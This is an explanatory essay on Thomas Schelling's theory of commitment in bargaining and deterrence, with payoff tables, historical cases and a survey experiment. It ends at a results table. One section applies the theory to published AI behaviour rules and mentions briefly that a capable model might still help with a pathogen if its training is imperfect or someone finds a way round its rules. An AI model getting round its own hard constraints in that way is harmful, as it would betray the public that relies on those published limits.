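# Publicly Known Restraint as a Strategic Strength: Schelling's Theory of Commitment and Constrained AI

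## How giving up an option can change what an opponent does

The game of chicken is a standard model of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two drivers head straight at each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or keep going. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. Each cell of the table shows the first driver's payoff on the left and the second driver's on the right.

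| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| First driver goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver has to guess what the other will do, because going straight is better against a driver who will swerve, and swerving is better against one who won't. Suppose the second driver thinks the first will go straight with probability p. Swerving then has an expected payoff of −p, and going straight has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Going straight is better only when p is below one in ten.

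If the first driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view, p becomes 1 for the second driver. Swerving now gives the second driver −1 and not swerving gives −10, so the second driver swerves and the first gets +1. The first driver has only lost the ability to turn, which was harmless to have, so the whole gain comes from changing the second driver's decision. The move is useless or harmful when it cannot change that decision. If the second driver doesn't see the wheel thrown out, the first driver has only lost a way to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, both get −10.

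In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on giving up options in order to change what an opponent does. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short retrospective from 1993, he recalled that the idea, which he thought of as commitment, came to him in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory. He had not read the book itself.

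### The vocabulary of commitment

A commitment is a step a party takes to change what others do, either by removing one of its own future options or by giving itself more to lose if it uses that option. Throwing away the steering wheel removes an option. A politician who publicly swears never to raise a tax can still raise it, but now has more to lose by doing so.

A commitment is credible when the other side believes it because the party making it will have a motive to carry it out, or no choice. Schelling begins *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military coercion, by observing that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Even a government that sincerely intends in peacetime to risk nuclear war for an ally may change its mind once the ally is invaded, and the adversary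 can foresee this. In *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) calls this a dynamic commitment problem, in which a party has an interest in pledging today to do something that it will have no interest in doing tomorrow.

Most commitments support a threat or a promise. A party making a threat says what it will do if the other side defies it, and a party making a promise says what it will do if the other side cooperates. Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings, in which a party says it will do something it would want to do anyway. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning. If she says she will shoot, but would much rather not, she is making a threat, and she has to find a way to make the trespasser believe her.

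A threat also needs an assurance, which people tend to forget, that those who comply will be left alone. "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also believes that stopping will save him. If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep coming. One of Schelling's children was beginning to take seriously a vague threat that he would get angry, until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," which meant that behaving could no longer prevent his anger.

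Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting something, while compellence, a word Schelling coined, aims to make an opponent do something or stop something already under way. The two differ in who has to move. A driver who parks across a road to deter another can stay there indefinitely while the other driver decides whether to hit the car. Someone who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it so fast that only its owner can prevent the collision, which is much harder to arrange. Compellence also needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can always comply tomorrow, and it needs a stopping point. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. A constraint that works well for someone guarding a line may therefore do little for someone who wants an opponent to retreat.

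Whether giving up an option can help depends on the kind of conflict. In a zero-sum conflict, one side's gain is always the other's equal loss. In a mixed-motive conflict, some outcomes are better for both sides than others. Schelling illustrates the difference with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins when they choose the same station and Holmes wins when they choose different ones, the game is zero-sum, and Holmes loses if Moriarty learns his plan. If instead both gain by getting off at the same station, but Holmes gains more at one and Moriarty more at another, the game has mixed motives. Once Holmes has irrevocably committed to the station he prefers, he wants Moriarty to know, because Moriarty's best reply is to join him there, which gives Holmes the larger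 gain.

Chicken is only barely a mixed-motive game. The payoffs add up to zero in every cell except the crash, where they total −20. Throwing away the steering wheel works only because both drivers want to avoid that crash. Slantchev remarks that very few real situations in international politics match the pure types, and Schelling thought that even war was seldom purely zero-sum unless it was a war of extermination.

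### Three ways of being bound

A party can bind itself to respond, not to yield, or not to attack. These constraints affect an opponent in different ways, but arguments about the value of giving up options often fail to distinguish them.

When a party is bound to respond to a provocation, its opponent has reason to expect a response. A private motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may be bluffing, because a lawsuit is a nuisance. An insurance company has to protect its reputation for future accidents, so the other side expects it to sue. In Cold War Berlin, the Western garrison had 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, far too few to hold the city against the Soviet army. Schelling wrote that what they could do was die, in a manner that guaranteed the matter would not end there. Their presence took away Washington's option of ignoring an attack.

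Someone who is bound not to yield, like the driver without a steering wheel, cannot make a concession, whatever the threat. Schelling imagines an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to buy a house for no more than $16,000, and whose directors cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, he has no reason to haggle and can only accept $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller has already bound himself not to accept less than $19,000, he will keep the house, and both will lose the sale.

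The classic military example is burning the bridge behind one's own army, which Slantchev illustrates with a stylised account of Stalingrad in 1942. The Red Army holds the city with a single bridge behind it. Each army most wants the city and regards a battle as the worst outcome. The Germans decide whether to attack by anticipating how the defenders will respond. If the bridge stands, the defenders will prefer retreat to battle, so the Germans attack and take the city. If the defenders have blown up the bridge, an attack means a battle, so the Germans pass the city by. The defenders therefore do better by giving up the option to retreat. Slantchev adds in a footnote that the real battle went differently. The river and the threat to shoot deserters did block the Soviet retreat, but Hitler wanted the city as a trophy and pressed the attack, with terrible losses to his own side. The argument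 holds only if the opponent ranks a battle last.

In this subject, restraint usually means that a party is bound not to attack. It is unable or unwilling to use certain kinds of force or harm, or to use them first. Enemies who have to talk to each other have long met in public places, where neither could massacre the other and get away with it. Schelling gives the military example of a country that everyone knows is close to having an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon. The country may have good reason to forswear the weapon, if it can find a way to, because a frightened enemy may otherwise strike while it still can.

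These constraints affect an opponent's incentives in different ways. If a party is bound to respond, its opponent has more to fear from provoking it. If it is bound not to yield, the opponent has less to gain from pressing it. If it is bound not to attack, the opponent has less to fear whatever he does, which can calm him if fear was driving him to fight or embolden him if fear was holding him back. The example of the driver who throws away his steering wheel therefore doesn't support a pledge of non-violence, which needs a separate argument.

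A single arrangement can bind a party in more than one way. A country that gives up its long-range bombers and digs its army in along the border becomes less able to attack and, if its positions leave no line of retreat, less able to yield. It is still useful to consider how each part of the arrangement affects the opponent's choice.

### Published behaviour rules for AI models

The question now applies to artificial intelligence because some developers publish how their models are meant to act. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, a document setting out how it wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company intends its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own answers using the document's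 principles. Anybody can read these texts, including people who will bargain with a model, compete with it or try to misuse it. They can look up what the developer intends, whereas they would mostly have to guess at a human negotiator's scruples.

Most of the safety rules in such documents resemble being bound not to attack. Fortune reports that one of Anthropic's "hard constraints" is that Claude must never provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) highlights the requirement that it not "kill or disempower" humanity. Both rules forbid a kind of harm without obliging the model to retaliate against anyone. They also overlap somewhat with being bound not to yield, because a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon, whatever the user offers or threatens, is refusing a concession. To that user, the model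 is like the agent with the $16,000 limit, while to everyone else it is like a party that has given up a weapon.

A rule about conduct differs from a limit on capability because people can still break the rule. Soldiers with a burned bridge behind them cannot retreat even if they want to. Under a Swiss order of April 1940, printed in every soldier's service booklet, the Swiss would fight if anyone attacked, and soldiers were to treat any word to the contrary, from any source, as enemy propaganda. The soldiers could still have laid down their rifles. Schelling thought the order was probably meant for discipline and morale, but he also considered its possible effect on an invader worth attention. An invader can see that a bridge has been burned, but the Swiss order could deter him only if he believed the soldiers would follow it. If he doubted that, he still had a reason to try forged orders.

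Published behaviour rules are like the Swiss order. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen cannot help anyone make one, but a model that knows how and has a rule against it might still help if its training was imperfect or someone finds a way round the rule. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Some published commitments bind the company rather than the model. OpenAI's "red-line principles", for example, include a commitment about how it will use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

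A predictable policy can still leave individual acts unpredictable. Everyone knew that an attack on West Berlin would meet a response, but Schelling noted that nobody had specified what the response would be. A policy can also include chance, as in what game theorists call a mixed strategy, where a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In chicken, if a driver goes straight one time in ten, at random, the opponent does equally well on average by swerving or going straight. The opponent can know these odds exactly and still not know what the driver will do on the next run. Schelling's practical example was someone who cannot afford a reliable trip-wire everywhere and so places occasional booby traps at random.

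AI rules contain both sorts of predictability. A hard constraint makes a particular act predictable to the extent that the model follows it, since readers know in advance that the model will refuse a certain request. But the law professor Yuval Shany observes, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that many parts of Anthropic's document offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. He nonetheless credits the document with making the model's decisions more transparent. Someone who has studied those principles knows roughly what the model is meant to weigh, but may be unable to predict what it will do when two of them conflict.

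Schelling argues that a party to a conflict can gain by visibly giving up some of its options, because its opponents then have to plan around what it can no longer do. The opposing view is that opponents who know a party's limits know what they can safely do to it, which is a reason to keep options open and stay unpredictable.

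## Schelling's case for binding oneself

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the owner would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between suits both of them better than no sale. But if the seller asks for $19,000, the buyer can expect her to take less rather than lose the sale, and if he offers $17,000, she can expect him to pay more. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that this reasoning never settles on a price, because wherever they stop, at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it.

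In the essay that became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling set aside the search for deals that make both sides better off and concentrated on bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. He thought the outcome of such bargaining depended on tactics, especially "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he merely says so, because he would say it whether or not it was true, so he has to make it true. He could move his business to another town, so that the house really was worth less to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. Schelling proposes that he instead make a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000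 the house would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. A forfeit of only $3,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still be willing to pay $17,000 and the seller could hold out for that.

Schelling points out that the seller can undo the bet by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer. She can threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, in which case he collects nothing, so he has good reason to accept. The buyer is then free to pay more, and the haggling starts again. To prevent this, the buyer needs a third person whom the seller can't easily reach, or bets with so many people that negotiating with all of them would cost too much.

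The example is artificial, but it supports Schelling's general claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". The claim also explains why qualities that people usually consider strengths can be handicaps in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn man. If a stranger on the porch says he will stab himself unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

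### Ways of becoming bound

Few bargainers can find anyone to take such a bet. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and he collected the imperfect ways they use instead.

A negotiator can stake his reputation on a public pledge. Union leaders who want a wage of $2, and expect an offer of $1.60, may tell their members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would come back with less. Once the members believe this, the leaders can't accept $1.60 without risking their own positions, and the company faces a strike that the leaders can no longer prevent. The method requires publicity, since the members have to know both the demand and the result. A company with no public of its own may therefore press for secret talks. A pledge is also more convincing if it rests on a principle. A company is more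 likely to believe that a union won't abandon a cost-of-living formula than that it could never accept a cent less than the odd figure the formula produced.

Governments make such pledges too. In 1955 the US Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which backed the defence of Taiwan. Schelling read the resolution as a ceremony, aimed mainly at the Soviet bloc, that strengthened the American obligation by ensuring that the United States would lose prestige if it backed down. He added that Congress couldn't do this for every small territory it wanted the Soviets to leave alone, because the resolutions would soon lose their value.

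Another method is to hand the decision to someone else. The house-buying agent whose directors can't meet again for months has instructions he cannot change. A principal can also choose an agent who wants different things. In one of Schelling's numerical examples, a player who replies to his opponent's move gets 1, because the opponent can predict his reply and exploit it. If he irrevocably gives the reply to a third person with other interests, the opponent's best move changes and the player gets 5. Even if the third person's reward of 2 comes out of that 5, he keeps 3. Schelling saw the same logic in proposals to give nuclear weapons to European governments, which might in some emergencies be less hesitant than Washington to use them. The principal also bears the consequences of what the agent does if the threat fails.

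Armies can cut off their own retreat, as in the story of the burned bridge. The Greek commander Xenophon, facing an attack he had not sought, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. When he had to storm a hill, he left the defenders a way to escape. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best army to Quemoy, an island he held just off the Communist mainland, where evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. Schelling called this shrewd, because it bound Chiang's American allies as well as his own troops. The United States might have preferred no commitment to Quemoy, but by 1958 it couldn't abandon the island under pressure without damaging its credibility elsewhere.

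A party can also gain by cutting off communication. When a couple argue over the telephone about where to meet for dinner, the one who names a restaurant and hangs up wins the argument. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he has no way of reaching the victim's family. But the person making the threat has to know that his message won't arrive. Otherwise, he may commit himself to a threat that nobody hears and then have to carry it out.

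Being unable to comply gives similar protection. In a compulsory secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so nobody has much reason to bribe or threaten them. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. A robber who believes the sign gains nothing by threatening the driver. In the previous section's terms, the driver is bound not to yield.

Troops stationed as a tripwire, like the Western garrison in Berlin, bind a government to respond. When the US administration asked Congress for authority to keep Army divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued explicitly that the divisions were there to leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that an attack would automatically involve the United States, rather than to defeat a larger Soviet army. The journalist Walter Lippmann compared such forces to the plate-glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone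 can break, but not without causing an uproar.

The Western troops in Berlin served as a tripwire only for the ground they occupied. The Western powers were firmly committed to West Berlin but only vaguely to the city as a whole, so when the Berlin Wall went up they could interpret their obligations as not requiring force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected them to choose that interpretation.

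Many of these methods leave the opponent with what lawyers call the last clear chance, the final opportunity to prevent an accident. In 1957 striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and halted 48 passenger trains and 144 freight trains. Each driver could stop his train more quickly than the strikers could get out of the way, so it was up to him to avoid killing them. In Schelling's countermove, the driver sets the engine to a slow forward speed, climbs down in full view, walks through the station and gets back on when the train catches up with him. While he is off the train, only the strikers can prevent the deaths. They could defeat this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, provided the driver learns of it before he leaves his cab.

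A promise needs a different kind of commitment from a threat, because the party relying on the promise has to control the commitment. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts. If the target of a threat had control over the commitment, it would release the threatener at once. The distinction matters for restraint, because a party that gives up a weapon to calm a frightened opponent is making a promise.

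### Deterring an attack

A small example shows how being bound to respond can prevent an attack. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender yields | −3 | +3 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −5 | −5 |

Retaliating hurts the defender more than yielding does, so a defender who is free to choose will yield after an attack. The attacker expects this, attacks, and gets a payoff of 3. If the defender has visibly bound itself to retaliate, attacking would give the attacker −5, so it doesn't attack and both sides get 0. The defender is 3 better off than if it had kept the option to yield.

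If the attacker is unsure what the defender will do and puts the chance of retaliation at q, an attack has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) − 5q, or 3 − 8q, which is negative when q is above 3/8. In general, the threshold is the attacker's possible gain divided by the sum of its possible gain and loss. If the prize were worth 15 instead of 3, the chance of retaliation would have to be above 3/4.

So the defender doesn't need to make retaliation certain, and Schelling gives a reason why it may not want to. A threat can fail regardless of its strength, because the defender has misjudged what the attacker wants, the attacker hasn't received the message, or the attacker has already committed itself. If the chance of such a failure is P, a defender bound to certain retaliation has an expected payoff of −5P. Without the commitment it would get −3, so the commitment is worth making only if P is below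 60 per cent.

The defender could instead bind itself to retaliate with a probability just above 3/8, which is still enough to deter an attacker who receives and understands the threat. If the threat fails, the defender's expected payoff is about −3.75, so this weaker threat is worth making as long as P, the chance of failure, is below 80 per cent. When P is between 60 and 80 per cent, only the weaker threat is worth making, and above 80 per cent the defender does better to make no threat.

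These figures assume that the chance of failure stays the same however strong the threat is, which Schelling called a somewhat special assumption. It may hold when a threat might fail because a message is lost. But opponents, like burglars, also differ in how much they fear punishment, so a higher chance of punishment will deter more of them.

### Threats that leave something to chance

That 3/8 chance of retaliation has to come from something the defender doesn't fully control. If the defender only says that it might retaliate and can still choose after the attack, it will yield, because −3 is better than −5, and the attacker knows this.

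Schelling gives the example of two men quarrelling in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, provided the rocking really might tip it over.

In a crisis between nuclear powers, the danger comes from accidents, false alarms, panic and misunderstandings. A Soviet leader in the 1950s might have been sure that no American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory, but less sure that a crisis over it would stay under control, and this uncertainty could deter him. Schelling compared the Western forces in Europe to a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of general war would grow as an invader advanced. On this view, even a force too small to win a limited war could help prevent one.

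Schelling used the same idea to define brinkmanship. He described the brink as a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people tend to picture, where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Two people roped together stand on the slope, and neither knows how many more steps they can take before they slip. One of them can frighten the other by moving down, because he may fall even if he doesn't intend to jump.

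Schelling's argument answers the common advice to keep an enemy guessing. An enemy who is unsure whether a government will choose to respond may reasonably bet that it will choose the easier course, but the threat is much harder to dismiss if the enemy is unsure whether the government could stay out of a war at all.

Risk is especially useful for compellence, which means pressing an opponent until he acts. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner cannot switch it off until the opponent complies. The owner would share in the disaster, so he could never start a certain one, but he might be willing to start a small risk of one. The risk has to stay small and the opponent has to be able to comply quickly, because a 1 per cent risk each week becomes a chance of about 41 per cent within a year.

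An ordinary deterrent threat isn't carried out if the opponent complies, but a threat that leaves disaster partly to chance may bring it about while he is still deciding. On the other hand, the threatener doesn't lose credibility if the opponent defies him and no disaster follows, because escaping a risk once doesn't show that the risk wasn't real.

### What a commitment needs in order to work

In the essay, Schelling called commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. Words are seldom enough to prove a commitment, just as a man can show someone his loaded gun in person but can't prove over the telephone that he has one. The opponent must also be able to understand the threat. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats tried to warn Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, of the damage he might do to his country in his dispute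 with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. According to Schelling, they apparently couldn't tell whether he understood them.

The evidence that makes a commitment credible can also help an opponent who attacks anyway. For example, a country may have to station troops in a disputed area in advance to show that it would fight for it, and Schelling points out that the enemy then knows exactly where the troops are.

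A commitment must also be hard to undo. If a government could cancel it with an announcement, it would be worthless. Opponents will look for loopholes. If a union has pledged itself to a wage based on "productivity", the employer can argue that the word has several meanings, which gives the union's leaders an excuse to settle for less. An opponent may also advance in steps, each too small to justify carrying out a large threat. Schelling's remedy is to attach a small penalty to each small, visible act. To stop a man from kicking a dog, for example, one would threaten him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, even though his distance from the dog doesn't matter in itself.

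The timing of a commitment also matters. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When a buyer and seller bargain there, the first to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. A police officer uses the same principle when he writes a car's number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, so that he can no longer tear the ticket up by the time the driver can threaten him.

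A commitment can demand too much even if it is visible and irreversible. If the owner of the house really needed at least $17,000, the buyer's bet would cause him to lose a house worth $3,000 more to him than her lowest price. Parties also differ in how well they can commit. A democratic government may find it easier or harder than a dictatorship to bind itself through public opinion, and Schelling regarded who can commit, and how, as largely an empirical question.

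### Myerson's assessment and Lebow's criticism

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) calls the book a masterpiece and argues that it changed the direction of game theory. In the 1950s most game theorists studied what groups of players could gain by cooperating, or reduced a conflict to one simultaneous choice. Both approaches tend to hide who moves first and what each player knows, which determine whether a commitment works. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed much of the later theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can bind themselves. Schelling was less satisfied with his influence, writing in a 1980 preface that he had hoped to turn game theory towards practical problems but that, with a few exceptions, its practitioners had stayed at the mathematical frontier.

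Myerson also shows how reputation can bind people who have not physically given up any option. In his example, two players meet twice and each time choose to be friendly or aggressive. At the first meeting, each gets 30 if both are friendly, but a player who is aggressive towards a friendly partner gets 50. If they met only once, both would be aggressive and get 20. At the second meeting, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, and in either case neither can gain by switching alone. They can therefore agree to be friendly at the second meeting if both were friendly at the first, and aggressive otherwise. A player who breaks the agreement at the first meeting gains 20 then but loses 30 at the second, so both have a reason to keep it.

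This works only if both players can tell when someone has broken the agreement. Myerson concludes that a country's adversaries must understand its deterrent policy well enough to judge whether the country is following it. If the terms are vague, the country will be tempted to deny that they apply whenever acting on them would be burdensome. His example is ancient Athens. Other Greeks could think Athens was determined to rule every island in the Aegean, or only those that Ionian Greeks had settled. The people of Melos, who were Dorians, argued for the narrower reading. The Athenians feared that their subjects would accept the broader reading and revolt if Melos stayed free, so they destroyed Melos.

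Myerson writes that a country needs a reputation "for resolve against provocation and for restraint in the absence of provocation". The reputation for restraint gives adversaries the assurance that a deterrent threat needs, which is that the threat won't be carried out if they don't provoke the country.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow criticises Schelling's theory for leaving out politics and misperception. In the game of chicken, the second driver sees the steering wheel fly out of the window and understands what it means, but governments often misread such signals. Schelling's own account of the Korean War includes examples. In a 1950 speech, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea, though he mentioned other obligations that would cover it. Schelling thought the Communist side may have taken this to mean that the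 United States would not fight, although he knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced them. Later that year China tried to warn that it would enter the war if American forces occupied all of North Korea, and the Americans either missed the warning or didn't believe it.

Much of this criticism has a good reply. In 1960 Schelling defended the assumption of rational calculation because it made theory possible, and he left it to later judgment whether the resulting theory was a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it. He also did not think that governments were perfectly rational. He wrote that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is present, which studies are ready and how forcefully particular advisers argue. The threat that leaves something to chance relies on these imperfections. As for politics, Myerson argues that many conflicts have several stable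 outcomes, and that history and culture help to determine which one people expect and therefore bring about.

The deterrence example can also allow for misperception. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the attacker will miss or misread the threat, a defender who commits to certain retaliation has an expected payoff of −3.5, compared with −3 for making no commitment. A government that had such an estimate could use Schelling's theory to decide how firmly to bind itself. Lebow's criticism is harder to answer when applied to the estimate itself, because making it requires knowledge that the theory cannot provide about how a particular group of leaders reads foreign signals and what pressures they face at home.

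## How a known limit on force can reassure opponents and third parties

Misreading an opponent is especially dangerous when each side would attack only because it expects the other to. Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The householder would be safer if he were unable to fire first and the burglar could see this, but looking more determined to shoot wouldn't help him.

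Two chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict* apply this reasoning to the nuclear forces of the late 1950s. If a surprise attack could destroy most of either side's bombers and missiles before that side could use them, each government had a reason to strike first whenever it thought the other was about to.

### When an opponent attacks out of fear

Suppose two countries can each hold or strike, with these payoffs.

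| | Second country holds | Second country strikes |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| First country strikes | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Peace is the best outcome for both countries, but a country that holds while the other strikes gets nothing. If a country puts the chance that the other will strike at p, its expected payoff is 10(1 − p) from holding and 8(1 − p) + 4p, or 8 − 4p, from striking. Holding is at least as good as striking only when p is 1/3 or less. When p is 1/2, holding gives 5 and striking gives 6, so even a country that wants peace will strike.

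The threshold depends on how much a country loses from each kind of mistake. If it strikes a country that would have held, it loses 2, because it gets 8 instead of 10. If it holds when the other country strikes, it loses 4. Schelling's general rule is that a country should hold if the odds of an attack are lower than the ratio of the first loss to the second. Here that ratio is 1 to 2, so a country should hold if the chance of an attack is below 1/3.

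If one country, the defender, visibly gives up the ability to strike first, its opponent's p falls to zero. The opponent now compares 10 with 8 and holds, and both get 10. The defender has lost an option it would have wanted to use only out of fear.

General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, made a similar argument in a 1957 speech. He said that the Soviet Union would be much less likely to attack if it knew the United States wouldn't attack first. He called American reluctance to strike first a military disadvantage that also helped to prevent a world war.

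Schelling found that among rational players such fears often do not feed on each other. In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking even after deciding not to, through accident or irrationality. In his example, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side's chance of an unintended attack is 20 per cent, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If each side's chance is 80 per cent, both attack. The better choice switches from peace to attack at 50 per cent, and further rounds of "he thinks that I think" do not change this.

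In one variant, one side has a 60 per cent chance of attacking unintentionally and the other, steadier side has a 20 per cent chance. The steadier side expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.12 from holding, so it attacks. Its opponent foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the steadier side could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing from attacking and 0.08 from holding, so it would hold. The opponent would know this and have no reason to attack deliberately. Both would be better off, even though the side that gave up the option of surprise was the less dangerous one.

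Each side's fear increases the other's when fear affects how likely each side is to make a mistake. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A frightened government will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss an attack but more likely to launch one by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way. In these conditions, a step that makes one side less afraid can reduce the danger to both.

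### When an opponent attacks for gain

Suppose the payoff for striking a country that holds rises from 8 to 12, and everything else stays the same. If an opponent expects the defender to hold, it gets 12 from striking and 10 from holding. If it expects the defender to strike, it gets 4 from striking and 0 from holding. It therefore strikes whatever it expects the defender to do.

If both countries are free to strike, both do so and each gets 4. If the defender visibly cannot strike first, it gets 0 and the opponent gets 12. The opponent attacks in either case, so the restraint doesn't cause the attack, but it triples the opponent's payoff and eliminates the defender's.

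Restraint can also create the temptation to attack. Suppose the defender disarms to show that it is peaceful, which makes it easier to defeat and raises the gain from attacking it from 8 to 12. An opponent that was content with peace now has a reason to attack.

A defender usually doesn't know whether its opponent is greedy or only afraid. Suppose that, without restraint, both countries will strike and each get a payoff of 4. Restraint would give the defender 10 if the opponent is only afraid and 0 if it is greedy, so restraint is worth choosing when the chance of a greedy opponent is below 60 per cent. The defender has less to gain if the two countries already trust each other enough not to strike, because restraint then only makes an existing peace more secure.

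A better protection against greed is to make the attack less likely to succeed. The opponent gets 12 if surprise works, but only 4 if the defender has enough warning to fight back. Peace is then better for the opponent as long as the chance of surprise is below 3/4. Schelling concluded from this kind of calculation that a country may gain by improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the vault they share. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

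### Which weapons to give up

A country can give up the ability to strike first without becoming weak, if it chooses its weapons carefully. Schelling distinguished weapons that are useful mainly in a first strike from those that can wait. A bomber on an exposed airfield may not survive an attack, so its owner is tempted to use it early and its enemy is tempted to destroy it. A missile on a hidden submarine can wait, and if it is too inaccurate to destroy the enemy's own missiles, it gives its owner no reason to go first. A force of such missiles removes the opponent's fear of a first strike and leaves the opponent little to gain by attacking.

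Schelling thought Americans should perhaps welcome Soviet missile submarines as well as their own, because a Soviet government confident that its forces would survive an attack would have less reason to strike first. He agreed that the US Navy had to continue its urgent search for ways to detect submarines, but suggested that Americans should hope the search would fail. He acknowledged that the resulting peace would depend on each side holding the other's population hostage.

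The same reasoning shows why fewer weapons may not be safer. Suppose a country can deter an attack only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy has to fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An enemy cheating on an agreed limit would therefore have to hide far more missiles if the limit was high. Schelling called this example greatly simplified and did not think it settled the general case for or against disarmament. But it shows that a pledge to disarm and a pledge not to attack first can have opposite effects.

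### Making an assurance credible

Fear of surprise attack also makes it more important to assure an enemy that it won't be attacked if it heeds a threat. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling points out that an enemy that expects to be attacked anyway has a reason to commit the forbidden act sooner.

Deterrent threats often provide this assurance without anyone stating it. Each day the opponent stays behind the line and nobody shoots at him, he has more reason to believe that staying there is safe. Compellence is harder because someone who orders an opponent to move back a mile also has to convince him that another demand won't follow. Schelling thought this was hard to show in advance, except perhaps through a long record of keeping one's word.

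Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the value of such a record. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, asking them to imagine advising the US president in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to harass American forces in the region if the United States refused, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was over.

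The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand and if it agreed. They also chose among four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died.

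The table shows how each fact changed the average answer, after adjusting for respondents' age, party and other characteristics.

| | Belief in China's assurance | Belief in China's threat | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | −0.21 | +0.45 | −0.20 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | +0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.25 |

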